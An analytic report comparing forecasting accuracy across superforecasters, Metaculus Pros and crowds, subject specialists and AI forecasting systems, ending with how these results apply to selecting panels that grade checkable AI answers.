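The exponent is another source of error. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that researchers can choose it freely, so an impressive result may partly reflect a value that happened to suit the questions they studied. In GJP's elite market, an exponent from one season worked well in the next, which offers some reassurance, but those seasons had similar questions and forecasters. In the 2022 study, extremizing sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, most of all for untrained teams,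 which had the least data.

An organisation without scored questions of its own has little basis for choosing an extremizing exponent. Averaging probits or log-odds is a reasonable start because it needs no tuning. Once enough questions have closed, the organisation can check whether events with an average forecast of around 70% happen more often than that, and extremize later forecasts if they do.

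## Professional forecasters and community forecasts on public platforms

GJP's last questions closed in 2015, and all its evidence came from one project's volunteers. Public forecasting websites have since produced similar comparisons, though not as designed experiments. Anyone can join, the site publishes a combined forecast, and the company running it selects the most accurate users. On Metaculus, those users' forecasts still count towards the combined forecast, so its crowd is harder to beat than GJP's sub-elite crowd, which lost its best members every year.

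### How the platforms combine forecasts

Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the site as a prediction aggregator and contrasts it with a prediction market. Users state probabilities instead of trading, and they build a track record as questions resolve, so Metaculus is in effect a very large prediction poll.

Metaculus's main public forecast is the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If five people forecast 40%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 95%, in that order, the ordinary median is 60%. If the last two forecasts each count three times as much as the others, the weighted median is 65%. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so the newest forecast counts most even if it is two months old.

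Metaculus developed a second aggregate forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes the result, much as GJP's formula did.

Neither figure is a plain average of everyone who ever answered. In GJP's data on market traders, discarding old forecasts alone improved a simple average by 12%. A professional team that narrowly beats the Community Prediction might therefore have beaten a simple average of the crowd by a wide margin.

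Good Judgment Inc. runs the other main site, Good Judgment Open, and recruits forecasters from it. The company's chief executive, Hatch, writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that users must answer at least 100 questions on the site before the company will consider certifying them as superforecasters.

Metaculus selects "Pro Forecasters" using its leaderboards and sells their work. Its page for prospective clients, *Pro Forecasters*, describes forecasts of respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In a reply to Hatch, Metaculus said it chooses Pros based on several years of records. Every Pro has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro on more than 900. The company estimates that every Pro has ranked in the top 0.1% of the site's forecasters.

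For records as long as these, with 176 questions, the formula for track-record reliability gives 0.88 to 0.96, depending on which earlier tournament the questions resemble. GJP's scores were less stable from season to season than the formula predicts, but a record spread over several years gives some protection against this.

Hatch insists that Pros are not superforecasters, because superforecasting is a team process with its own training and certification. The two groups may forecast equally well, but a result for one is only indirect evidence about the other.

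### The best few against the whole community

In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, Metaculus employee Nikos Bosse compared a crowd that included everybody, which GJP's Season 4 test lacked, with small groups of its best members. For each yes/no question, he ranked the participants by the reputation they had earned before it opened and took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. He then combined the top group's forecasts, and separately everyone else's, using the weighted median that Metaculus uses for its Community Prediction.

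The top five forecasters always did worse on average than everyone else. When the analysis included questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, top groups of 10 to 20 sometimes did better than everyone else, and top groups of more than 20 reliably did. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, everyone else outperformed every top group.

The full Community Prediction, which includes the best forecasters and everyone else, was even harder to beat. Top groups almost always did worse, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they never did better on average. But removing the best forecasters always made the community's forecast worse. The Metaculus Prediction, which includes everyone but gives more weight to skilled forecasters, beat all the other methods in most cases. It also extremizes the forecast, and Bosse did not test the two adjustments separately, so extremizing may account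 for part of its lead.

Removing people with the lowest reputations also made the community's forecast slightly worse. Bosse had expected the opposite. New users start with a reputation slightly below average, so this filter may have removed mainly newcomers, some of whom were good forecasters.

These results may differ from GJP's, where just two elite teams beat hundreds of ordinary forecasters, because the top groups on Metaculus were much less like teams. They were volunteers who happened to answer the same question, perhaps months apart, and nobody had asked them to keep their forecasts up to date. GJP's elite forecasters made more than five forecasts per question. A reader of Bosse's post suggested that outdated forecasts could explain the whole result. Ten excellent forecasts that are months old may well be less accurate than the forecast of a crowd of 200 in which somebody responds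 to the news every day.

The reputation score is another weak point because it reflects participation as well as accuracy. Bosse says the entire analysis depends on whether reputation is a good proxy for past performance. The samples also shrink quickly as the minimum number of forecasters rises, from 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters to 175 with at least 200 and only 27 with at least 600. Bosse gives no margins of error for the differences between groups.

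The analysis is better evidence about how a platform should use its volunteers' forecasts than about whom it should hire. A platform that already receives hundreds of free forecasts would lose accuracy by publishing only those of its top ten users. But a paid group would probably update its forecasts more often than those users do, and its members could discuss the questions.

Another reader pointed out that skilled forecasters cost far more than casual ones. The practical choice may be between five experts who charge $200 an hour and 200 anonymous internet users who will forecast for very little money. The reader had never seen good data on how to divide a fixed budget between skill and numbers.

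### Crowd size and popular questions

Larger crowds on Metaculus tend to have better scores, but Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found that scores improved most while a question had fewer than ten forecasters, and only slowly after that. This agrees with the formula for averaging correlated errors, in which ten judges achieve 90% of the possible reduction. One of Bosse's readers calculated a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters on a question and its Brier score.

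Even that weak relationship may not be due to crowd size, because popular questions may be easier. Bosse's results support this. As the analysis narrowed to more popular questions, the top five forecasters improved along with the full community, and a group that always has five members can't have improved by growing. A bigger crowd does have a better top five to choose from, but all the groups' scores rose and fell together and got slightly worse at the same point, around 500 forecasters, so differences between the questions are the simplest explanation.

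A better test is to draw small groups at random from the people who answered a question and compare them with the full crowd on that question, so that difficulty is the same for both. Bosse's random groups did much worse than the community, but the estimates are rough because there were only ten draws per question.

This method tends to exaggerate the value of a larger crowd, because a small random group is more likely to miss the latest forecasts. But it may also understate that value, because the group's members may have seen the community's forecast before giving their own. Ten people chosen from a crowd of 500 would then have already learned something from the other 490. In the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, Schoenegger recalls entering every forecast on the first day of a Metaculus tournament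 to avoid being swayed by other people, a precaution most users probably don't take.

### Professionals against the community

The cleanest test would have professionals and ordinary users answer the same questions at the same time, without seeing each other's forecasts. Metaculus says its regular AI tournaments give the same questions to its Pros, its community and AI systems. However, the main scores in its tournament reports compare Pros with AI systems, not with the community.

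*ai forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of the company's own analyses, allows an indirect comparison of Pros and the community. It describes a leaderboard that estimates the skill of AI models, Pros and the Community Prediction on one scale. In May 2026 the best model was close to the community and about 16 points behind the Pros, so the Pros probably led the community by a little less than 16 points. For scale, 16 points was roughly the difference between OpenAI's models GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

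The lead is substantial, but the review gives no margin of error for it, and the estimate combines results from different sets of questions. The estimate also comes from a company that sells the Pros' forecasts.

There is less evidence for Good Judgment Open. Hatch argues that superforecasters are accurate because they are a diverse group of trained people whose forecasts the company combines, but gives no scores comparing them with the site's other users on the same questions. If the company made such a comparison, it would have to say whether superforecasters could see the public site's forecast. If they could, better scores would show only that they knew how to improve on that forecast.

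### Superforecasters, the public and market prices

Superforecasters and a sample of the public answered the same questions on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasting systems. Half of the benchmark's questions, such as whether a country will have more riots than usual over the next month, come from databases. The rest come from Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket.

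At first the median superforecaster forecast ranked first and the median public forecast second, ahead of every AI model. Both are crowd forecasts, but only the superforecasters were chosen for accuracy. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the superforecasters' Brier score as 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. It gives only a rank for the public, so the size of the superforecasters' lead is unclear.

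On questions taken from public platforms, superforecasters can also be compared with the crowd or market that was already forecasting each event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, examined the forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024. On the 57 platform questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, and the platforms' forecasts from the day the answers were due scored 0.100. The difference of 0.017 has a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035.

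The superforecasters could see the platform's forecast from ten days earlier, and some used it. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. The result shows that they added something useful to the crowd's forecast, since they also beat its newer and more accurate figure, which was not on the question sheet. An organisation that can consult a public forecast and also pay for an expert opinion is in much the same position. The result does not show that 39 people working without the crowd's forecast would have beaten the crowd.

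### Real-money markets

Only some of those 57 questions came from a platform that uses real money. The main evidence on larger markets concerns US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, which traders forecast by buying and selling futures contracts. Longterm Wiki reproduces a statement by Good Judgment Inc. that superforecasters outperformed the futures markets by 22% in 2024. The statement also quotes a *Financial Times* journalist who wrote in July 2024 that superforecasters had consistently outperformed those markets.

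The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the 22% is based on very few decisions. The figure also comes from the company that sells the forecasts, and its statement includes neither the underlying scores nor a margin of error.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a case from September 2025 in which superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score by only 0.013 on the 0-to-2 scale, and it had a better expected score only if the chance of a cut was above 96%. The superforecasters may have been right to be so confident, but one correct forecast isn't enough to show that, because the market also considered a cut very likely.

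After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply towards an end to interest rate rises, according to Good Judgment. Its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had not signalled an end to the rises, and they were right. This example is more telling because the superforecasters and the market disagreed, but Good Judgment chose it.

A skilled minority of traders may largely determine a market price. In the study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement towards the right answer. But 3% of its 1.72 million accounts is more than 50,000, which is still a large group, even if far fewer of them trade on any one question.

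Beating a market like this would therefore mean beating other skilled people who have money at stake. The Polymarket finding does not imply that a panel of a dozen could replace these traders, because different traders may be well informed about different events, and a panel chosen in advance would have to cover all of those events.

### AI systems against superforecasters

AI systems have overtaken ForecastBench's public sample and caught up with its superforecasters. By October 2025, the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best model at that time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues projected from the trend that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

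In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several models to search for news, make forecasts and combine them. Its comparison with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

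By August, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from the public platforms, where Dominus recorded 76.6 for the system and 75.6 for the superforecasters. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the superforecasters ahead on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

The superforecasters' apparent decline is an artefact of the scoring, because their forecasts had not changed since 2024. ForecastBench subtracts the platform's own Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, averages the differences, and adds back the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. It then converts the result into an index:

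index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

The superforecasters' average difference stayed at −0.017. But as harder questions resolved, the average difficulty rose from about 0.056 to 0.077, which lowered their index from 80.3 to 75.6. A reader comparing the two dates might conclude that people had become worse at forecasting.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on, and that today's systems are compared with an old human score. The second objection is serious because the newest systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the benchmark has to link them statistically through models that answered other sets. The institute acknowledges that this link becomes less reliable over time and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The lack of updating matters less, since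 AI systems also give only one forecast on each platform question. Discussion might have helped the superforecasters, but nobody has measured by how much in this setting.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market, and some did. GPT-4.5 had seen the platforms' forecasts, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with theirs. Dominus calculated that repeating the figure on the question sheet would earn an index of about 71, and found that three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better.

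However, copying can't explain the best results. Cassi's system beat the platforms' latest forecasts by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), similar to the superforecasters' lead of 0.017. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, these two had the strongest evidence of improving on the crowd. Neither result would be significant after correcting for the number of entries tested, but both entries had attracted public attention before the analysis, so it is reasonable to judge them separately.

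### AI systems against Metaculus Pros

Metaculus runs a more direct contest in which professional forecasters (Pros) and AI systems (bots) answer the same new questions. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions that the bots faced. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

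On yes/no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the Pros 70%, the score would be 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or about −15. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
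| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Not significant (p = 0.94) |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros' lead almost disappeared within about a year. A score of −20 means giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, while a score of −0.3 means a difference of less than half a per cent.

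The Pros still did slightly better as individuals. In spring, nine of them beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings are less reliable than the team scores, because with so many entrants, some will rank too high or too low by luck.

Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the main site. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup. As de Neufville says, these contests were not controlled comparisons, but their results are hard to reconcile with a large human lead.

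Rank in an open contest can also be misleading. Most people in a large online crowd answer only a few questions, so anyone who takes part regularly will look exceptional. A simpler bot run by Metaculus finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 participants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. The same caution applies to the claim that Pros are in the top 0.1%.

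*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) states that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised systems. Both benchmarks support equality with the best humans, but not superiority, since the best systems are level with superforecasters and Pros and well ahead of the public sample. The human side of these contests is also changing, because many top forecasters now use AI for research. In a 991-person experiment cited in the Metaculus review, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%.

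### Small and large teams of bots

The bot tournaments also offer an unusually good comparison of a small elite with a large crowd, because Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions and tested teams of different sizes on another. Luck on the test questions therefore could not affect which bots were chosen for a team. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.3 against the Pros, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

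In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50. The differences among the smallest teams were too uncertain to show which size was best.

This is the opposite of Bosse's result for people, where the whole community beat its best members. Timing may be one reason. Metaculus scored the bots' forecasts at a single moment, so members who had stopped updating did not hurt a small team's score. The bots' mistakes may also be more alike than people's. Of the 39 bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey in autumn 2025, 34 used one of the few leading models. Adding a weaker bot built on the same model adds noise but hardly any new information. The maker of one successful bot deliberately included a model whose forecasts differed from the others', and Metaculus suggests testing teams of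 strong bots that complement each other instead of adding the next bot in the ranking.

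## Whether forecasting skill carries over to other subjects

Superforecasters earned their records on questions about elections, wars and prices, most of which closed within months. Their wider reputation rests on the claim that people selected for accuracy on geopolitical questions will also be accurate in fields where they have no training. It would be no surprise if superforecasters beat the public at forecasting virology, but if they matched virologists, one panel could cover many subjects. The popular version of the claim is that skilled generalists even beat specialists in the specialists' own field.

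GJP's data show only that skill carries over within one tournament. People who were accurate on a random half of their questions were usually accurate on the other half too, but a random split puts similar topics in both halves. Testing whether skill carries over between subjects would require ranking people on one subject, such as elections, and then scoring them on another, such as epidemics. Even that would not show whether skill carries over to specialist fields, because forecasters could research most of the tournament's questions in the news.

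Crowd forecasts seem to stay calibrated across many topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This result is about crowds, so it does not show that the same individuals forecast best in every domain.

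### Disease outbreaks and laboratory work

A fair test needs specialists to answer questions in their own field, which the intelligence analysts' market did not ensure. In 2022, technicalities and colleagues looked for such tests and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study compared the forecasters' pooled forecast with the specialists', and the forecasters were ahead by about 3%. That study was an unpublished extension of disease-forecasting research by Johns Hopkins University and the forecasting company Hypermind.

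Leech and Yagudin's IFP article describes what appears to be the same result, from a Hypermind talk about 217 disease-forecasting problems. Experienced forecasters did 3% better than "the expert average", and specialists who also had forecasting experience did best. The article does not give the size of each group. "Expert average" is also ambiguous. If it means the typical specialist's score rather than the score of the specialists' pooled forecast, the comparison favours the forecasters.

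A 3% lead on a Brier score of 0.20 is only 0.006, less than the standard error of 0.010 in GJP's 136-question Season 4 comparison. Unless the two groups' forecasts were unusually similar, 217 problems would probably be too few to distinguish such a lead from chance. However, the specialists had all volunteered to forecast and may have been better at it than their colleagues, so the result may understate the forecasters' advantage over typical specialists.

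Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths. Metaculus is an open crowd, so this result does not show whether people selected for their accuracy on geopolitical questions also forecast well on other subjects. Leech and Yagudin warn that such comparisons often fail to control for group size or how often each side updated its forecasts.

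Parry, Williams and colleagues ran a more direct test in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026). Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with large language models (LLMs). Before the results were known, superforecasters and specialists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

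| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of a third group, 30 biosecurity specialists, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to the actual results, mainly because they expected novices to struggle. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their techniques are for a beginner. On the effect of AI, the superforecasters were nearly as wrong as the virologists, predicting a gain of about 8 percentage points where the virologists predicted 10.

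The evidence is limited. If the trial's two groups were about equal in size, only five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. The difference between superforecasters and all specialists was not statistically significant in either condition. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups held in just over 75% of the samples.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

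The largest comparison took place from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how people first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, who debated and forecast again. The final forecasts therefore reflect what each side thought after hearing the other's arguments.

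By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

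Individual participants, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions do little to separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, so the results are also weak evidence that the two groups were equally skilled.

The two sides tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each side gave to what happened. The first three rows cover AI systems' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth covers their gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

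| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did much better than the superforecasters, but still badly. If the Olympiad predictions were scored as yes/no forecasts on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, superforecasters would score 1.91 and specialists 1.67, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.50.

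The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

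### Forecasts of AI progress

An earlier contest on AI produced similar results. Starting in 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

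*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the opposite ranking, claiming that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. But the sentence it quotes in support covers only forecasters, who expected slower progress than occurred. The 2026 account is the better guide because it is more specific about who did well and when.

Since June 2025 the institute has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 specialists from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Pay depends partly on accuracy. In the first three surveys, superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts of AI progress were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters predicted less progress than specialists in 26%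 of cases and more in 4%.

Most of these questions are still open, so the comparison mainly shows what each side believes. The early outcomes suggest that both sides are still too cautious about AI's test scores. In late 2025 the median specialist expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. (A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.)

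Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than specialists do. In the spring 2026 survey, both groups forecast the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median specialist did. For the end of 2026, specialists predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey ended.

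Another LEAP question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven mathematics problems. The median specialist put the chance for 2030 at 20.4%, and the median superforecaster put it at 20.5%. A solution counts only once the institute that awards the prize has accepted it, which happens at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, relied on that rule to put the chance for 2027 at 2%, and the skill of reading a question's rules closely does carry over to any subject.

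Some of LEAP's figures are easy to misread. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this share is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 5% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their correct answer to LEAP's question is then 13.5%.

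### Why superforecasters lost their lead

Lack of knowledge is the most obvious explanation, and it fits the results on AI tests. Leech and Yagudin observe that in very technical fields such as research mathematics, outsiders may not even understand the question. Access to information can matter as much as training. For example, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and later very high, but Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February.

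But specialists also missed developments in their own fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Similar specialists then overestimated how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory, so knowing biology did not enable specialists to predict how quickly AI would improve or how useful it would be.

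Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change explains more of the pattern. They predicted less change than specialists on AI tests, green technology and the laboratory trial. They did worse where change was fast and better where it was slow. GJP may have selected for this habit, since most of its yes/no questions ended with the status quo unchanged. A forecaster who learned there to start from a low base rate would have scored well, but would then have been badly wrong about AI.

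However, base rates can change over time. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median superforecaster predicted 8% for 2030, which requires just under five doublings, and the median specialist predicted 20%, which requires just over six. They disagreed about how long rapid growth would last, which a generalist can study without being an engineer.

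Any explanation is uncertain because few questions have resolved. The specialists' lead on AI in the 2022 tournament comes from four questions, two of them about mathematics, and one unexpected advance in AI could have decided all four. Those who expect superforecasters to recover their lead can also point to effort. In LEAP's early surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, while the median specialist spent 44.

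The result also depends on which specialists take part. LEAP looked for the prominent people that policymakers would consult, and fewer than one in ten of those on its lists took part. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for differences in the known characteristics of such people, and their main conclusions did not change. But such adjustments cannot fully correct for an interest in forecasting, which may make volunteers more accurate than their colleagues. If so, matching these volunteers is a better result for superforecasters than matching typical specialists.

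### Choosing specialists by their track record

An organisation can score specialists on questions in their own field and keep the most accurate, rather than choose between untested specialists and outsiders with good records. Technicalities and colleagues tentatively recommended this for machine learning, with 40% confidence that it might be better to look beyond generalists to competent practitioners who are keen to forecast. They argued that predicting what a larger AI model will be able to do requires some understanding of how such models work.

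The disease project supports them, since specialists with forecasting experience did best there. In GJP's data, neither advanced degrees nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so an organisation should not rely on credentials instead. Ruhl, who co-wrote the white paper on government forecasting, sees platforms more as a way to identify experts than to beat them, and thinks they do this more reliably than a PhD does.

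Leech and Yagudin make a practical case for generalist forecasters. If only the generalists have track records, a policymaker can identify the best generalist but not the best specialist. The best generalist may well be more accurate than an average specialist, even if the best specialist would beat both. This advantage disappears once specialists have track records too.

The main difficulty is that specialist fields are small. Suppose an organisation knows everyone's skill exactly and can pick either the top 2% of a large pool of generalists or the best 12 of 60 specialists. The chosen generalists average 2.4 standard deviations above their pool in general skill, while the chosen specialists average only 1.4 above theirs in skill in the field. If general skill correlates at t with skill in the field, the generalists' advantage in the field shrinks to 2.4t. The specialists are therefore better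 if t is below about 0.58, even if their training gives them no advantage. If t is 0.8, they need an advantage from training of about half a standard deviation to match the generalists. None of these studies measured t, so an organisation would need to estimate both t and the advantage from training to know which panel would be better.

Combining forecasts from superforecasters and subject specialists may matter more than choosing between the two groups. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. In the laboratory study, the 15 people with the best scores over 12 questions were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists, with no virologists among them.

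Accuracy records also go out of date in a fast-moving field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. Good short-range scores may still be a poor guide to accuracy on distant events. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, so selecting the most accurate of them would not have settled whose long-range forecasts to believe.

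## Applying the results to panels that grade checkable AI answers

Graders of AI answers decide, for example, whether a proof is valid or a diagnosis is correct. An organisation can score its graders the same day if somebody already knows the right answers, whereas forecasters cannot be scored until the outcome is known, often months later. The Good Judgment Project's results suggest giving grading work to a few people of proven accuracy instead of a large pool, but that conclusion depends on four premises.

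| Premise | Evidence it needs | Nearest result from forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation can score graders on items with known answers | Test items that have certain answers and resemble the real work | GJP scored people on over 100 questions in most seasons |
| Graders differ in accuracy, and the differences last | Early scores that predict later ones | Poll rankings correlated at about 0.4 between seasons |
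| Ordinary graders share errors that numbers do not remove | Crowds whose accuracy stops rising well short of 100% | Pairs of elite teams beat hundreds of ordinary forecasters |
| A better panel repays the cost of finding it | Screening costs and the volume of work | None |

### Test items with known answers

A gold item is a test item whose answer the organisers know and the grader does not. Gold items that look like ordinary items show how graders perform when they cannot tell they are being tested. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled a company that pays annotators but can check only a sample of their work. They concluded that gold items should have highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary items. In their trials with online workers, such items revealed people's behaviour better than traditional attention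 checks.

Certainty is hard to achieve. *Crowd-based Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews* (2018) describes a test in which online workers classified 374 research papers. For nearly half of the papers marked as misclassified, either the researchers' answer key was wrong or the researchers could not settle the answer after a careful reading.

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong at random, a grader who is right 90% of the time on yes/no items will score 86%, and one who is right 80% of the time will score 77%. The gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 9. Errors in the key distort the comparison more if they are the same mistakes that most people make, because the best graders then lose marks for correct answers.

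Gold items also need a mix of correct and wrong answers. If 90% of an AI system's answers are correct, a grader who approves everything scores 90%. Organisers should therefore count separately how many correct answers a grader rejects and how many wrong ones they accept.

Narrow questions make scoring easier. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared doctors with two AI systems in ten scenarios, each performed by two patient actors. Rankings based on specific items, such as whether the doctor or system carried out the right physical examination, were more consistent between the two actors' performances than rankings based on several of the broad ratings.

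### How many gold items a test needs

If a grader is right with probability p, the standard error of their score on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). On 100 items, that is 3 percentage points for a grader who is right 90% of the time and 4 for one who is right 80% of the time. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so the true gap of 10 points is two standard errors. On 25 items, the standard error doubles to 10 points, and the gap is one standard error. The weaker grader would then score higher about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% on 100 items. A 95% grader and a 90% grader would each need to grade about 220 items for the gap between them to equal two standard errors.

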